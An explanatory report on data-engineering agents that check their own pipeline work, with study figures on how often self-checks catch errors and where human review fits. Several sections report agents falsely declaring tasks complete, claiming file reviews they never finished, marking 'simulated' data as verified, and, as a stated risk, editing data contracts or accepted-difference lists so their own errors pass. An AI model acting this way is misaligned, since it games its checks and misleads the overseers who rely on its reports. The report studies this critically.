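# Data-engineering agents that check their own work, and the oversight of their changes to production pipelines

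## What does it mean for a data-engineering agent to verify its own work?

A data pipeline is a chain of programs that moves data from its sources, transforms it and writes it to tables. A company's sales reports, accounts and machine-learning data usually come from such pipelines. Data engineers write the code and fix it when it breaks. They now give part of that work to data-engineering agents, which are language models that plan, write, run and revise pipeline code through tools such as a database connection or a command line. An agent normally checks its result before handing it over. Some companies treat a passed check as a reason to skip human review before the change reaches production, the live pipelines and tables that reports and customers depend on.

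### A daily revenue table

Suppose an online shop wants to know its revenue for each day. Its order system keeps one table of orders, with a date and a status for each, and another of the items in each order, with their prices. Put side by side, three orders might look like this:

| Order number | Date | Status | Prices of the items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1001 | 3 March | completed | 40 and 20 |
| 1002 | 3 March | returned | 30 |
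| 1003 | 4 March | completed | 50 |

The pipeline copies the records out of the order system (extraction), computes the daily sums (transformation) and writes them into a reporting database (loading). Microsoft's documentation also describes a variant that loads the raw records into the reporting database first and transforms them there. Every table has a schema, which lists its columns and their types, and the code depends on it. If somebody renames the status column, any code that filters on status breaks.

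Dates and prices are in different tables, so the code needs a join, which matches rows of two tables on a shared column, here the order number. A join can unintentionally change a table's grain, which the Kimball Group's guidance on designing data warehouses defines as exactly what one row represents. A row represents one order in the orders table, one item in the items table, and one day in the finished revenue table. After the join, order 1001 takes up two rows because it has two items, so code that counts rows will report four orders instead of three. Google Cloud's *SQL concepts for joins* shows how the reporting tool Looker avoids this error by counting distinct order numbers.

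Recomputing the results for every day since the shop opened would be wasteful, so the nightly job is often an incremental run, which processes only records that are new or changed since the last run. The result then depends on what earlier runs left behind. A pipeline is idempotent if it gives the same final table however often the same records arrive. The tool dbt, which engineers use to write transformations in the database language SQL, supports incremental runs, but dbt's *About incremental models* warns that they are the easiest place to break idempotence by accident.

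A data test is a query for rows that break an assertion, and it passes if it finds none. dbt comes with four, and dbt's *Add data tests to your DAG* applies them to a table much like the shop's. The order number must be unique and not empty, the status must come from a fixed list (placed, shipped, completed, returned), and each order's customer must exist in the customer table. dbt advises engineers to run the tests whenever they write new code and whenever they run the pipeline in production, because the source data can change even when the code doesn't.

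### The agent's loop

Now someone asks an agent for "a table of daily revenue". Meng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DataClawEval*, a benchmark of 100 tasks that they drew from engineers' production code, break such a job into ten steps. Condensed, and with the shop's request as the job, they go like this:

1. Read the request and work out which tables it concerns.
2. Inspect the schemas and some sample rows. Here the agent has to infer rules that nobody spelled out, such as which column joins orders to items, which timestamp counts as the order's date, and where a day begins and ends.
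3. Write the SQL or Python.
4. Run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment.
5. Check the result, for instance by counting rows, adding up the revenue column and looking for empty values.
6. Revise whatever failed, then run and check again.
7. Declare the job done and leave the finished table behind.

Self-verification is the checking in steps 5 and 6, where the agent chooses the checks, runs them and interprets the results. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from command-line work. An agent had to write a script that waits until a database is ready, and it wrote its own small parser for the database's address. Before finishing, it tested the script with an address that included a port number. The error message showed that the parser had mistaken the host and port for the database's name, so the agent removed the parser, ran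 the script again and saw it work.

The same study classifies the outcome of an agent's check as "error", "no error" or "unresolved", where "unresolved" covers a check that crashed or timed out. "No error" means only that the checks the agent ran found no defect. To learn whether a solution was correct, the researchers had to rebuild it in a fresh environment and run the task's official grader on it.

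The declaration in step 7 may itself be false. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) describes agents that report success when the state of the system contradicts them, such as a retail agent that announces a return request although no return exists. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in personal apps, such false reports made up 75.8% of the failures among agent designs that signal completion explicitly. A pipeline agent ends its work with the same kind of message, although these tasks do not involve data engineering.

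### Running, passing and being right

A check on the revenue table can answer three questions of very different difficulty. The first is whether the code runs, and the database returns an error if it doesn't, as when a query misspells a column. The second is whether the output passes the tests. Someone first has to write assertions, such as that each date appears once and that no day's revenue is empty or negative, and a query can then check them. The third is whether the output means what the person asked for. Order 1002, for example, was returned, so revenue for 3 March is 60 if the code leaves out returned orders and 90 if it includes them. Both versions of the code run, produce a table of two rows, and pass every test in this paragraph.

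*Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) lists other mistakes of this type, all of which give the user a normal-looking answer: a query groups by the wrong key, a report gives total revenue when the decision needed revenue per customer, or an agent says it left out trial accounts when its query counts them.

A clean run on test data is weak evidence that a program computes what was intended. To address this, Meng and colleagues had experts alter the correct program for each task in ways that still ran, then kept revising the input data until the altered and correct programs gave different outputs. Without these revisions, many wrong programs could have produced the same output as the correct one. Similarly, the shop's two readings of "revenue" give the same number on a day without returns, so a test on that day's data can't show which reading the program uses.

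An oracle is missing, which is the testers' word for a source of right answers to judge outputs against. In *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, Mughal and Bilal (2026) give the example of a function that checks whether a year is a leap year. The function returns "false" for 1900, and to judge that result, the tester has to know that 1900 was not a leap year. The leap-year rule is public, but for most programs nobody knows the right outputs in advance, and working them out by hand is laborious. This is called the oracle problem. Their review covers 83 studies that use language models to write oracles or act as them, and 42 of these reach a verdict without any external specification.

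The revenue table is fairly hard to verify. Nobody computed the correct figures beforehand, since the pipeline is meant to produce them, and the request did not define revenue. The staff may not agree on a definition either. The accountants will subtract returns, while a marketing team measuring demand may prefer to keep them in. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) points out that one engineer's or user's oracle can differ from another's, and for practical purposes it leaves the decision to whoever wrote the change, person or machine. If an agent wrote the change, its work is judged against its own reading of "revenue".

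### Silent and loud failure

A run that stops with an error is a loud failure. For example, a revenue table is late, someone notices, and an engineer investigates. A silent failure is a run that reports success but leaves wrong data. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) makes the same distinction for the tools that agents call. A broken call usually returns an error or times out, but sometimes it returns a well-formed response with an HTTP success code and the wrong number.

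Pipelines failed silently even before agents wrote them. *Auto-Validate by-History* (2023) reports that when incoming data changes, such as how a column codes its values, the recurring pipelines that use it tend to go wrong without an exception or error message. Pipelines start each task based on whether the previous one succeeded, so a revenue job that outputs 90 instead of 60 but ends in "success" can trigger a monthly report and a sales forecast that both use the wrong figure.

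Agents fail silently often enough to worry about. *Fail Loudly* (2026) examined 580 runs in which DS-STAR, a data-science agent that repeatedly verifies its work, scored zero. In 405 of them (69.8%), the agent had returned output that looked normal but was incorrect. The share is lower but still large in general programming. In *TinyMonOS*, Monperrus (2026) had Claude write an operating system and its compiler, and 45 of the 113 defects produced no error message. An evaluation of agents should therefore count silent failures separately from those that raise an error, as *ArrivalBench* (2026) does for agent-written pipelines. A grader that only labels code safe or unsafe would record both a crash and a wrong table as failures, although the crash is much better for the shop.

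### How independent is the check?

Mughal and Bilal suggest asking what one would point to in defending a check's verdict. For pipelines, a useful version of that question is whether the check could be wrong for the same reason as the work. Common checks can be roughly ordered by how independent they are of the work, starting with the least independent.

The agent bases its test and its code on the same reading of the request. If it took revenue to include returns, its test will check for 90. Monperrus found an example of this problem in the compiler. A defect made programs compute array positions wrongly, but the test program used the same wrong formula to write and read its array, so the errors cancelled and the test passed. The defect surfaced only when a program had to read an array that the Linux kernel had written. Some of the agent's improvised checks were worse because they printed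 a success message after a step had failed.

A fixed test that other people wrote earlier is not based on the agent's misreading of the request, but those people had never seen the request either. A test for unique dates can pass even if the agent uses a different definition of revenue from the shop's. A test that only records what the code does today will catch later changes but accept any bug already there.

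A second model can read the request afresh and flag a question about returns, which no fixed test will do. Its independence depends on how it differs from the first model and on what information it receives. Mughal and Bilal treat agreement among several programs written by the same model as weaker evidence than a comparison with an independently developed program. If both models are the same, one could fairly rank this check below the fixed test.

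The next method is to compare the output with known results. If the new code, run on February's orders, gives the total that the accountants signed off for February, then the code and the accountants probably treat returns the same way. Monperrus's agent used this method while the old human-written tools were still available, comparing its own linker's output with theirs byte for byte. The method needs a reference, which a brand-new table lacks, and if February had no returns, a matching total would prove little about how the code treats them.

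The most independent check is a person, especially the one who asked for the table and can say what they meant. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal-assistant system that Wu ran in production. People looking at the output caught roughly 70% of its silent failures, while 4,286 unit tests and the system's health checks kept passing through most incidents. This evidence comes from one researcher's account of one system. Human review also works only if the person actually looks. Half of the 28 prompts that Monperrus typed during the operating-system project were nudges of three words or fewer, such as "go" and "proceed", and Monperrus chose the agent's recommended option in seven of eight multiple-choice questions.

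This order is not based on measured error rates. Mughal and Bilal call their ranking of oracles conceptual and note that, in practice, a well-tested reference program can be a better guide than a faulty specification.

### Where the reviewer can drop out

"Human review" covers several separate decisions, and a company can drop one and keep the rest.

| Point | What a reviewer looks at | What might pass if nobody looks |
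|---|---|---|
| Plan | The agent's assumptions and intended steps | Returned orders count as revenue |
| Code | The SQL or Python | The plan leaves returns out, but the filter is missing |
| Merge, which publishes the change to production | The finished change and its test results | The new table replaces one that another team still uses |
| Run | When the job starts, and on how much data | The job recomputes ten years of orders at midday |
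| Repair | The agent's fix after a failure | The error message goes away and its cause stays |

Commercial products already let users choose among these points. Google Cloud's *Data Engineering Agent overview* says that users can require the agent to get their approval for its plan, or pre-approve the plan in the prompt so that the agent proceeds without stopping. The agent fixes compilation errors by itself, but a person must run or schedule the pipeline. The agent can also infer quality checks from a table's schema and sample rows, but these checks reflect the data as it is, including any existing errors.

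Repair is perhaps the hardest part to judge from a test result alone. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines* (2026) sorts pipeline failures into six classes, including bad data, schema changes, and infrastructure and scheduling faults, and notes that the symptom usually appears several steps downstream of the cause. An agent that gets the failing step to run again may therefore not have fixed the step that caused the failure.

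*Data Agents* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) ranks data agents by autonomy on a scale from level 0, where people do everything, to level 5. At level 1, a person executes and verifies every suggestion. By level 3, the agent designs and runs the pipeline while people review plans and outcomes, and at level 4 people no longer supervise it. The paper places the most advanced systems of early 2026 just short of level 3.

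The case for going further rests on volume, speed and the cost of engineers' time. IBM's *What is agentic AI data engineering?* says that data teams spend much of their time on "firefighting", that one renamed column can set off hours of debugging, and that an agent could deal with a failed nightly job without waking anyone. It also warns that an agent might reprocess huge volumes of data during business hours. IBM sells such tools and gives no figures for the savings. Monperrus does give a figure for delay. Replacing the human-written build tools took 6.2 hours of agent activity spread over four days, with the agent stopping after every phase until a person told it to continue. Removing those go-aheads would have lost very little checking, because they involved hardly any, but it does not follow that the shop could do without the accountant who asks about returns.

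The harder objection to human review is volume. According to *Pipeline Denotational Design* (2026), agents now produce pipeline code faster than any human can review it, so requiring a person to read everything will either delay the work or lead reviewers to approve changes without reading them. The paper also predicts that silent errors will multiply for the same reason. It proposes building pipelines from typed operations that rule out an accidental change of grain, rather than trusting the agents' own checks. That would deal with the two rows for order 1001, but someone would still have to decide whether order 1002 counts as revenue.

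## How often does an agent's own check catch its own mistake?

An agent that hands over a revenue table has almost certainly checked it. It is harder to establish whether the check would have found a mistake, because an observer has to know both what the check showed and whether the work was right at that moment. Luo and colleagues (September 2026) determined both for ten models on TerminalBench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, each with an official grader. The agents' first checks exposed about six in ten wrong solutions. Of the solutions that passed those checks, barely half were correct.

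### Replaying a run to its first complete solution

Each model tried every task three times, using the same control program, Terminus-2, which lets a model type commands into a terminal and does not tell it to test anything. Three language models then read the log of each run and marked the earliest point at which the agent had a complete solution that it could have submitted. The researchers re-ran the agent's commands up to that point in a fresh environment and called the official grader. The replay worked for 2,498 of the 2,549 runs they tried.

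One task, for example, was to finish a proof that addition gives the same result in either order. The agent wrote a full proof. The replay stopped at that point, and the grader rejected the proof. In the original run, the agent then compiled the proof, got an error message, replaced the faulty step and compiled again without errors. The study records this as a wrong first solution, an exposed error and a successful repair.

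The results below are averages across the ten models.

| Rate | Counted among | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent ran a check | Runs with a complete solution | 99.53% |
| Check gave a usable result | Runs with a check | 99.36% |
| Check exposed an error | Wrong first solutions | 61.43% |
| Solution really was wrong | Solutions where the check showed an error | 92.65% |
| Check passed | Correct first solutions | 90.25% |
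| Solution really was correct | Solutions that passed | 51.52% |
| Final solution was correct | Wrong first solutions with an exposed error | 49.36% |

The 61.43% is based on labels for only the first round of checks, up to the first change the agent makes in response. A round is labelled as exposing an error if its output visibly contradicts the task, even if the agent at first overlooks the contradiction. The figure therefore measures how often the evidence appeared in the output, which may be more often than the agent understood it.

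Checking was still well worth the effort. On average, 31.9% of first solutions and 57.3% of final ones were correct, a gain of 25.4 percentage points, and even the model that gained least improved by 14.6 points. About 68% of first solutions were wrong, checks exposed 61% of those, and agents repaired 49% of the ones exposed. Multiplying these averages accounts for roughly 21 points of the gain. The rest probably came from later rounds of checking, or from agents that kept working on a solution that had passed.

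Agents are also weak at repair. Across the ten models, the share of exposed errors that an agent repaired had a correlation of 0.98 with its final accuracy. A model that programs well will do well on both measures, so the correlation doesn't prove that better repair would produce better results. A training experiment in the same paper provides better evidence. The researchers let a small model produce its first solution, had a stronger model take over to check and repair it, and trained the small model on that continuation. Final success rose by 9.7 to 16.9 points for the three models trained this way. Part of the improvement came from better first solutions, although the training examples showed only the checking and repairing.

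### What a passed check is worth

The 51.52% depends heavily on how often the work was right before the check, which was about a third of the time on these tasks. On other tasks, the share of passed work that is right could be different.

To separate the two, take the study's pass rates as fixed. Correct work passes 90.25% of the time. Wrong work passes 38.57% of the time, which is everything the checks did not expose, counting the few unresolved checks as passes. If a share *p* of changes is right to begin with, the share of passed changes that is right is

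0.9025 × *p* ÷ (0.9025 × *p* + 0.3857 × (1 − *p*)).

For 1,000 changes, that gives:

| Right before the check | Right and passed | Wrong and passed | Share of passed changes that is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 271 | 270 | about 50% |
| 700 | 632 | 116 | about 84.5% |
| 950 | 857 | 19 | about 97.8% |

In every row, passing the check multiplies the odds that a change is right by about 2.3. The rest of the difference between rows comes from how often the agent's changes were right before the check. In the last row, 5% of all changes are wrong, compared with 2.2% of those that pass, or about one in 45. If the shop's agent publishes 50 passed changes a week without review, roughly one a week will be wrong, and the check will not have flagged it.

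The share of alarms that are real also depends on how often the agent's work is wrong. In the study, 92.65% of the errors that checks flagged were real, mostly because so much of the work was wrong. If 950 of 1,000 changes were right, the checks would flag 31 of the 50 wrong changes and about 90 correct ones, so only about a quarter of the alarms would be real. A false alarm might lead an agent to "repair" a query that worked, though this seems to be uncommon. Among the three models that Luo and colleagues trained, fewer than 2% of runs turned a correct first solution into a wrong final one.

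However, the pass rates vary between models, and in an unexpected direction. GPT-5.5 got 49.2% of its first solutions right, but its checks exposed only 49.6% of the wrong ones. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, got 12.0% right and exposed 69.8% of its mistakes. Still, 64.2% of the solutions that passed GPT-5.5's checks were correct, against 29.8% for Qwen3.5-9B, because more of GPT-5.5's first solutions were right. GPT-5.5 also repaired three-quarters of the errors its checks exposed, while Qwen3.5-9B repaired fewer than a quarter.

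One plausible reason is that a strong model avoids the mistakes that are easy to find, so the ones it does make are harder to find. The study did not test this. If it is right, a company that moves to a better model will get fewer wrong changes, but a larger share of those will get past the model's own checks.

A reviewer should therefore give little weight to a pass from a weak agent, and someone else will usually have to fix the mistakes its check finds. Work that a strong agent has passed can deserve trust, but mostly because of the agent's record of getting things right the first time. That record applies only to the type of task it came from. An agent that gets 95% of small changes to the revenue table right may do much worse on its first job with an unfamiliar payroll system, and it will report just as confidently that its work passed.

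### The same misreading in the code and the test

An agent that misreads "revenue" is likely to build the same misreading into its test. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much this kind of shared error reduces a model's ability to catch its own faults. They had five language models write programs for three sets of Python tasks and kept programs that ran but gave some wrong answers, leaving out those that failed more than half of the reference tests. Each model then wrote tests, either in the same session where it had written the faulty program or in a new session with only the task description. A test counted as catching the fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

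Tests from the continued session caught about 14% of the faults, and tests from the new session about 25%. Once a model could see the code, adding the task description made almost no difference, which suggests that it was taking the expected answers from the code. Asking it to reason step by step, or to question and revise its own tests, did not close the gap. Writing more tests did not close it either. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when asked to verify the programs and 4,374 from the description alone, and the smaller set caught more faults. In most set-ups the tests ran nearly every line of the programs, so they probably missed faults because their expected answers were wrong.

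*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) reports that models given buggy code wrote more tests that confirmed the bug (3.84%) than tests that exposed it (2.98%), though most tests did neither. Reasoning models tended to write more confirming tests. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) describes the same mechanism, in which the model treats the faulty behaviour as intended and writes a test that passes only if the code behaves that way.

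These results support using a new session, which takes little effort to start, but it still missed three faults in four. The model that misread "revenue" once can misread it again from the same sentence. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that even with a clear specification and inputs that trigger the fault, corrected test suites caught at most about 30% of the faults in model-written code.

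These detection rates are much lower than the 61% from the terminal tasks, but the two are not comparable because Konstantinou and colleagues excluded programs that crashed or were obviously wrong. Many of the terminal errors are of that kind, such as the proof that didn't compile. A misread definition of revenue is closer to the faults in the Python experiment.

### Checks that look in the wrong place

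Errors shared by the code and its tests explain only some of the mistakes that an agent's checks miss. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, examined 249 cases in which an agent submitted wrong code for finite element analysis, which engineers use to compute how a structure bends or vibrates. In 73.1% of them, the agent's tests missed or inadequately covered the conditions under which the code failed. The agent relied on generic consistency checks in 70.3% of cases, and its tests contained the same error as the code in 28.5%. These categories overlap. The three language-model judges that assigned them chose identical labels in only 104 cases, so the exact shares are somewhat uncertain.

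Testing the revenue table only on a day without returns would be a coverage problem, and confirming that no day's revenue is negative would be a generic check. Either can happen even when the agent has understood the request, because it hasn't looked at a case where right and wrong code give different results.

Finding such a case is a separate skill from writing the code. Hamdi and colleagues had models write tests without running any code, and counted a test as good if it accepted a correct program and rejected known wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.1 was the best of 15 models at writing the programs (87.1% correct), but only 49.9% of its tests were good. GPT-6 Astra got 82.4% of the programs right, and 82.6% of its tests were good. A company that chooses an agent by its coding scores may therefore get one that is mediocre at writing tests.

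Agents sometimes see evidence of a mistake and don't act on it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents, most of them on question-answering tasks. In 68 of the runs, the log contained evidence of the error before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in seven runs, didn't mention it in 41, and acknowledged it but carried on in 19. In one of those 19, a checking agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms in question as verified. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents use such evidence successfully, but it suggests that telling an agent to gather more output will not be enough.

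### Wrong values and checks that never happened

Wang and colleagues also cite two sets of figures on how agents handle and report evidence, both from earlier papers. Those papers include details that matter for pipelines.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) found that agents flagged an explicit tool error in 91.3% of trials and a plausible wrong value in 58.8%. Kraishan placed a layer between six models and their tools to introduce one fault per trial. Some faults produced an error message, such as a timeout. Others let the call succeed but changed a number by 20 to 60 percent or removed an item from a list. The agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of comparable trials in which the call had worked properly, so some of the 58.8% was probably not a response to the wrong value.

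An agent's check is itself a tool call. If a query for the total of the revenue column returns a plausible but wrong number, the agent has to know roughly what the total should be to notice the error. Kraishan instructed one pair of models to check after every call whether the result was as expected. Detection of wrong values went from 60.6% to 59.6%. The models were fairly small or old, and the test counted only what an agent wrote, so an agent that noticed a problem but didn't mention it was counted as having missed it.

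The other figures concern checks that agents claim to have made. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on reviewing sets of files, for instance to decide whether a payments service was ready for release. The files fitted into each model's working memory, and a file counted as read if a single line unique to it had appeared in the agent's tool output. Even so, the agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed that the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. These two groups together are the "80%" in the later study and make up about 55% of all runs.

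Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Stronger models were no more likely to disclose an incomplete review than weaker ones from the same family. The rates may be higher than in everyday use, since Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to be long and tedious after simpler ones failed to produce false claims reliably. However, checking 40 downstream tables is also a long and tedious task.

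Luo and colleagues counted a check only if the agent had run a command, so invented checks do not inflate their 99.53%. A company that relies on the agent's closing message could mistake an invented check for a real one unless it compares the message with the query log. A simple program can do this for some claims, such as whether the agent read from a given table.

### How far the numbers carry over to pipelines

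Three models labelled the runs in the terminal study, and each was 77% to 87% accurate on 20 runs that people had reviewed. All three agreed on exactly where the first complete solution appeared in 74% of runs. If that point was misplaced, the grader assessed the wrong version of the work. One of the labelling models, GLM-5.2, was also one of the ten models tested. The study used only one control program, and agents might check their work more or less thoroughly with another.

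The study's strongest proprietary models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both now have successors. Newer models probably get more first solutions right, so a solution that passes their own check is more likely to be correct. It is unclear whether they also catch a larger share of their mistakes, and the comparison between GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B gives some reason to doubt it. Claude Opus 5, one of the newer models, had an estimated 96.5% chance of solving one of Hamdi and colleagues' tasks at least once in three attempts when it could run and revise its code, and a 77.1% chance of succeeding in all three. It could usually find a correct solution, but it did not reliably recognise when it had submitted a wrong one.

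The largest difference from pipeline work is in the tasks. A terminal task has a grader and a fairly complete specification, and the "daily revenue" task had neither. Wrong pipeline code also tends to return a table that looks normal. The 61% figure may therefore be too optimistic for pipelines, though nobody appears to have measured the equivalent rate for them.

Existing data benchmarks measure related things, but not how often agents catch their own mistakes. Meng and colleagues score self-verification, but they give credit for inspecting the output, for example by counting rows or checking totals. If pipeline agents behave like terminal agents, nearly all of them will earn some of that credit whether or not they find anything. In *ArrivalBench*, pipelines by three Claude models passed 98.9% to 100% of tests on fixed data and still often went wrong when the timing of the records changed,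 but the benchmark supplied those tests, not the agents. The wrong but normal-looking outputs from DS-STAR, the data-science agent that repeatedly verifies its work, are more relevant. They show that such errors can survive self-checking, but a sample of failed runs cannot give a detection rate.

Researchers could probably measure directly how often an agent's own check catches its mistakes. Meng and colleagues already have a correct program for each of their 100 tasks, so researchers could rebuild the first finished table from each run, compare it with the correct table, and see what the agent's check had shown.

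## Where does self-checking reduce errors?

An agent's check is most useful when the right answer comes from outside the agent. If a query misspells a column, the database rejects it regardless of how the agent understood the request. If last month's revenue table still exists, the agent can compare its new figures with the old ones. But an error message shows only that the code can't run, while a complete set of old results can confirm nearly every number in a table.

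### Letting the agent run its code

*Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) measured what agents gain from running their own code. It tested small open models on fifteen tasks with transport and city data, such as cleaning a timetable, under three conditions. In the first, the model replied once, without tools. The second added a summary of the input files, with column names and sample rows. In the third, the model could read files, run its code, look at the output and revise the code before a hidden grader checked the result. Eight versions of the Qwen model made 600 attempts under each condition.

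| Failures | One reply | One reply with summary | Could run and revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script crashed | 158 | 146 | 2 |
| Wrong logic | 116 | 76 | 44 |
| Malformed file | 16 | 24 | 23 |
| All failures, including other kinds | 338 | 267 | 115 |

Crashes almost disappeared once the models could see the error messages. Logic errors fell too, but the summary alone accounted for more than half of that drop. Malformed files did not become rarer. In one task, seven attempts failed because the agent wrote labels containing commas without quotation marks, so some rows had six or eight fields under a five-column header. Reading the file back with an ordinary CSV reader would have exposed this, but nothing required the agent to do this check.

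The gain appeared to depend on whether the agent could run its work. When the task was to convert a file of cultural sites into a clean table, the models failed all 55 attempts without tools or a summary and succeeded in 45 of 55 with tools. When the task was to write a query for Wikidata, an online database that the agents could not reach, 14 of 40 attempts succeeded with tools and 15 of 40 with only the summary. García-Carrasco and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis, since the tasks also differ in other ways.

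Strong models may not need self-checking on easy tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a much larger model, solved all fifteen tasks in one reply. But every model gained from checking and repair on Luo and colleagues' harder terminal tasks.

### Running in the wrong database, or with the wrong schema

A database also catches many schema mismatches, such as a renamed status column. The error message includes the old name, so the agent can look up the new one.

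Some schema errors are harder to repair because the fault lies in a different file. *A Hybrid Dependency-Aware Framework for Task Decomposition and Dynamic Agent Generation* (Grynets, Kaskun and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to move 1,006 files of database code from Oracle to PostgreSQL. A language-model pipeline produced new scripts for 623 of them, and 380 of those ran. Functions, procedures and indexes often failed because the model had incomplete information about the target schema. The paper argues that an agent should fix a syntax error immediately, but that a missing table may mean another job has to run first. In that case, asking the model to rewrite the script again would not help.

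Some of the 380 scripts that ran may still give wrong results, since Grynets and colleagues report no comparison with Oracle's output. *PolySQL* (2026), a study of model-written queries on different database systems, suggests how common this could be. It examined queries that were correct on SQLite, a small database that most benchmarks use, but wrong on another system. In 61% of these failures, the query was valid but its logic had changed, and only 8% came from invalid syntax.

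### Fixed data contracts

Suppose the order system starts writing "R" instead of "returned" in its status column. The schema hasn't changed, so the revenue query still runs, but its filter no longer excludes returned orders and they are counted as revenue. A data contract, which is a checkable agreement on the fields, types and rules that a table must satisfy, can catch this if it lists the permitted status values.

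How much a contract catches depends on which rules it contains. Gargouri and Reza (2026), in *A Multi-Layer Testing Framework for Automated Data Quality Assurance*, planted 16 faults in tables of football results. A basic set of tests found seven of them. It found all four in a batch of missing and duplicate identifiers, three of the six in a mixed batch, and none of the six in a batch with problems such as a missing team name or an invalid match status. When people added more rules, the tests found all 16.

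GPT-4.1-mini wrote extra rules from the column names, types and sample rows. With those added, the basic set also found all 16 faults, so the model's rules could replace the human ones in this experiment. But only nine of its 25 tests were useful. Four duplicated existing tests, and twelve ran without adding anything, so a long list of passing tests is weak evidence that a contract is good. The experiment was small and included no faults in how a pipeline computes totals, which is where the shop's revenue table is most likely to go wrong.

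A contract protects against an agent's mistakes only if the agent can't change it. An agent that sees a failed status test could add "R" to the list of permitted values, and the test would then pass even though the returns were still counted as revenue.

### Comparing the new system with the old one

In a migration, an agent has much more to check its work against. When a company moves a pipeline to a new database, the old system has already computed the table, and the new code should usually produce the same one. Comparing the two outputs is called reconciliation.

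Suppose the shop moves its revenue pipeline and runs both versions on the same three days of orders:

| Day | Old revenue | New revenue | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 March | 200 | 150 | −50 |
| 11 March | 150 | 200 | +50 |
| 12 March | 180 | 180 | 0 |
| Total | 530 | 530 | 0 |

The agent could reconcile them in four steps:

1. Count the rows. Both tables have three.
2. Match the keys, which here are the dates. Every date appears once in each table.
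3. Add up the revenue column. Both totals are 530.
4. Match the rows by date and list those with different revenue. This returns 10 and 11 March.

The cause is an order for 50 placed late in the evening of 10 March. The old system used the shop's local time, but the new one uses a standard time several hours ahead, so it assigns the order to 11 March. The first three checks pass because no money has gone missing. The average, minimum, maximum and standard deviation also agree, because the two days happen to have swapped values. If the late order had been for 30, the maximum would have differed and revealed the problem.

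Row differences also help the agent repair its table. An agent that learns only that the table is wrong has to guess why. If it learns that one day's total is 50 too low and the next day's is 50 too high, it can search for an order for that amount near midnight.

Commercial tools follow much the same steps. Snowflake's *Data validation* describes three levels of comparison for data moved into Snowflake's database. One compares structure and row counts, and another compares statistics such as sums and averages. The most detailed level computes a short code from the contents of each row, compares the codes on both sides, and examines individual cells where the codes differ. Only this level would find the error in the shop's three days, and Snowflake leaves it off by default because it uses the most resources. Comparing a table with one row per day in full takes few resources, so the shop has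 little reason to skip this level.

Users can also list differences they accept, such as an empty text field in place of a missing value. Someone other than the agent should probably approve that list. Otherwise the agent could record its own mistake as an accepted difference.

The value of a comparison also depends on how the second table was produced. Gargouri and Reza found that three tables matched exactly across two databases, but they had copied the finished tables from one database to the other. Such a match shows that the copy is intact, but any error in the original calculation would be in both databases.

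### What companies checked, and what people still did

*Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (Corchero, Williams and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed industrial account. It describes two campaigns that changed how existing programs are built or packaged, but not what the programs do. The programs were not data pipelines, but comparing the campaigns is useful because one had much better automatic checks than the other.

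In both, ordinary programs sorted the code repositories into types, collected information about each one and wrote the prompt. A language model then did the migration. Fixed programs checked the result and, if it failed, sent the errors back to the model up to three times. The model never judged whether its work was right. The team gave newer models more of the writing but kept all the checking in fixed programs, because one missed error could harm hundreds of repositories.

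For the C++ programs, the model only extracted facts from the old build file, such as library names, and templates were used to generate the new one. The system then built each program and ran its tests. The Python programs varied much more, so the model wrote the new packaging itself. The system could check that a package was complete and that its help command still worked, but the owners might discover a wrong choice of library only when they deployed the program.

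The team that owned the code received each change as a pull request, a proposal it could accept or reject. Corchero and colleagues counted the outcomes at least two months later.

| | C++ build files | Python packaging |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic checks | Data format, build, unit tests | Packaging rules, help command |
| Work left to the owners | Review and deployment | Review, testing in use, deployment |
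| Pull requests | 2,039 | 294 |
| Accepted | 698 (34.2%) | 31 (10.5%) |
| Rejected | 165 (8.1%) | 64 (21.8%) |
| No decision | 1,176 (57.7%) | 199 (67.7%) |

Owners accepted the better-checked changes about three times as often. The checks may not explain the whole difference, since the C++ campaign also covered more similar programs, started earlier, and had an engineer working part-time to support reviews. The acceptance figures also don't measure error rates, since in 34 of 51 repositories where owners had rejected a Python change, they later completed the migration themselves, and 14 of those teams reused most of the proposal. Most proposals received no decision, so better generated code alone would not have cleared the queue.

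Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* describes a case with actual data pipelines, where the agent had less to check its work against. Spotify was retiring two datasets that about 1,800 pipelines used directly, and the agent had to replace the old fields with new ones. At first it often guessed wrongly which new field matched which old one. The team then wrote out the mappings in tables and told the agent to leave a comment wherever the choice needed human judgement. Few of the affected repositories had unit tests that ran when the code was built, so the agent couldn't verify its changes, and the owners tested them by hand.

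The project delivered 240 automated pull requests. Spotify estimates that it saved ten weeks of engineering work, which is also its estimate for doing the whole migration manually. The estimated saving doesn't subtract the time the owners spent testing, so the real saving was probably smaller.

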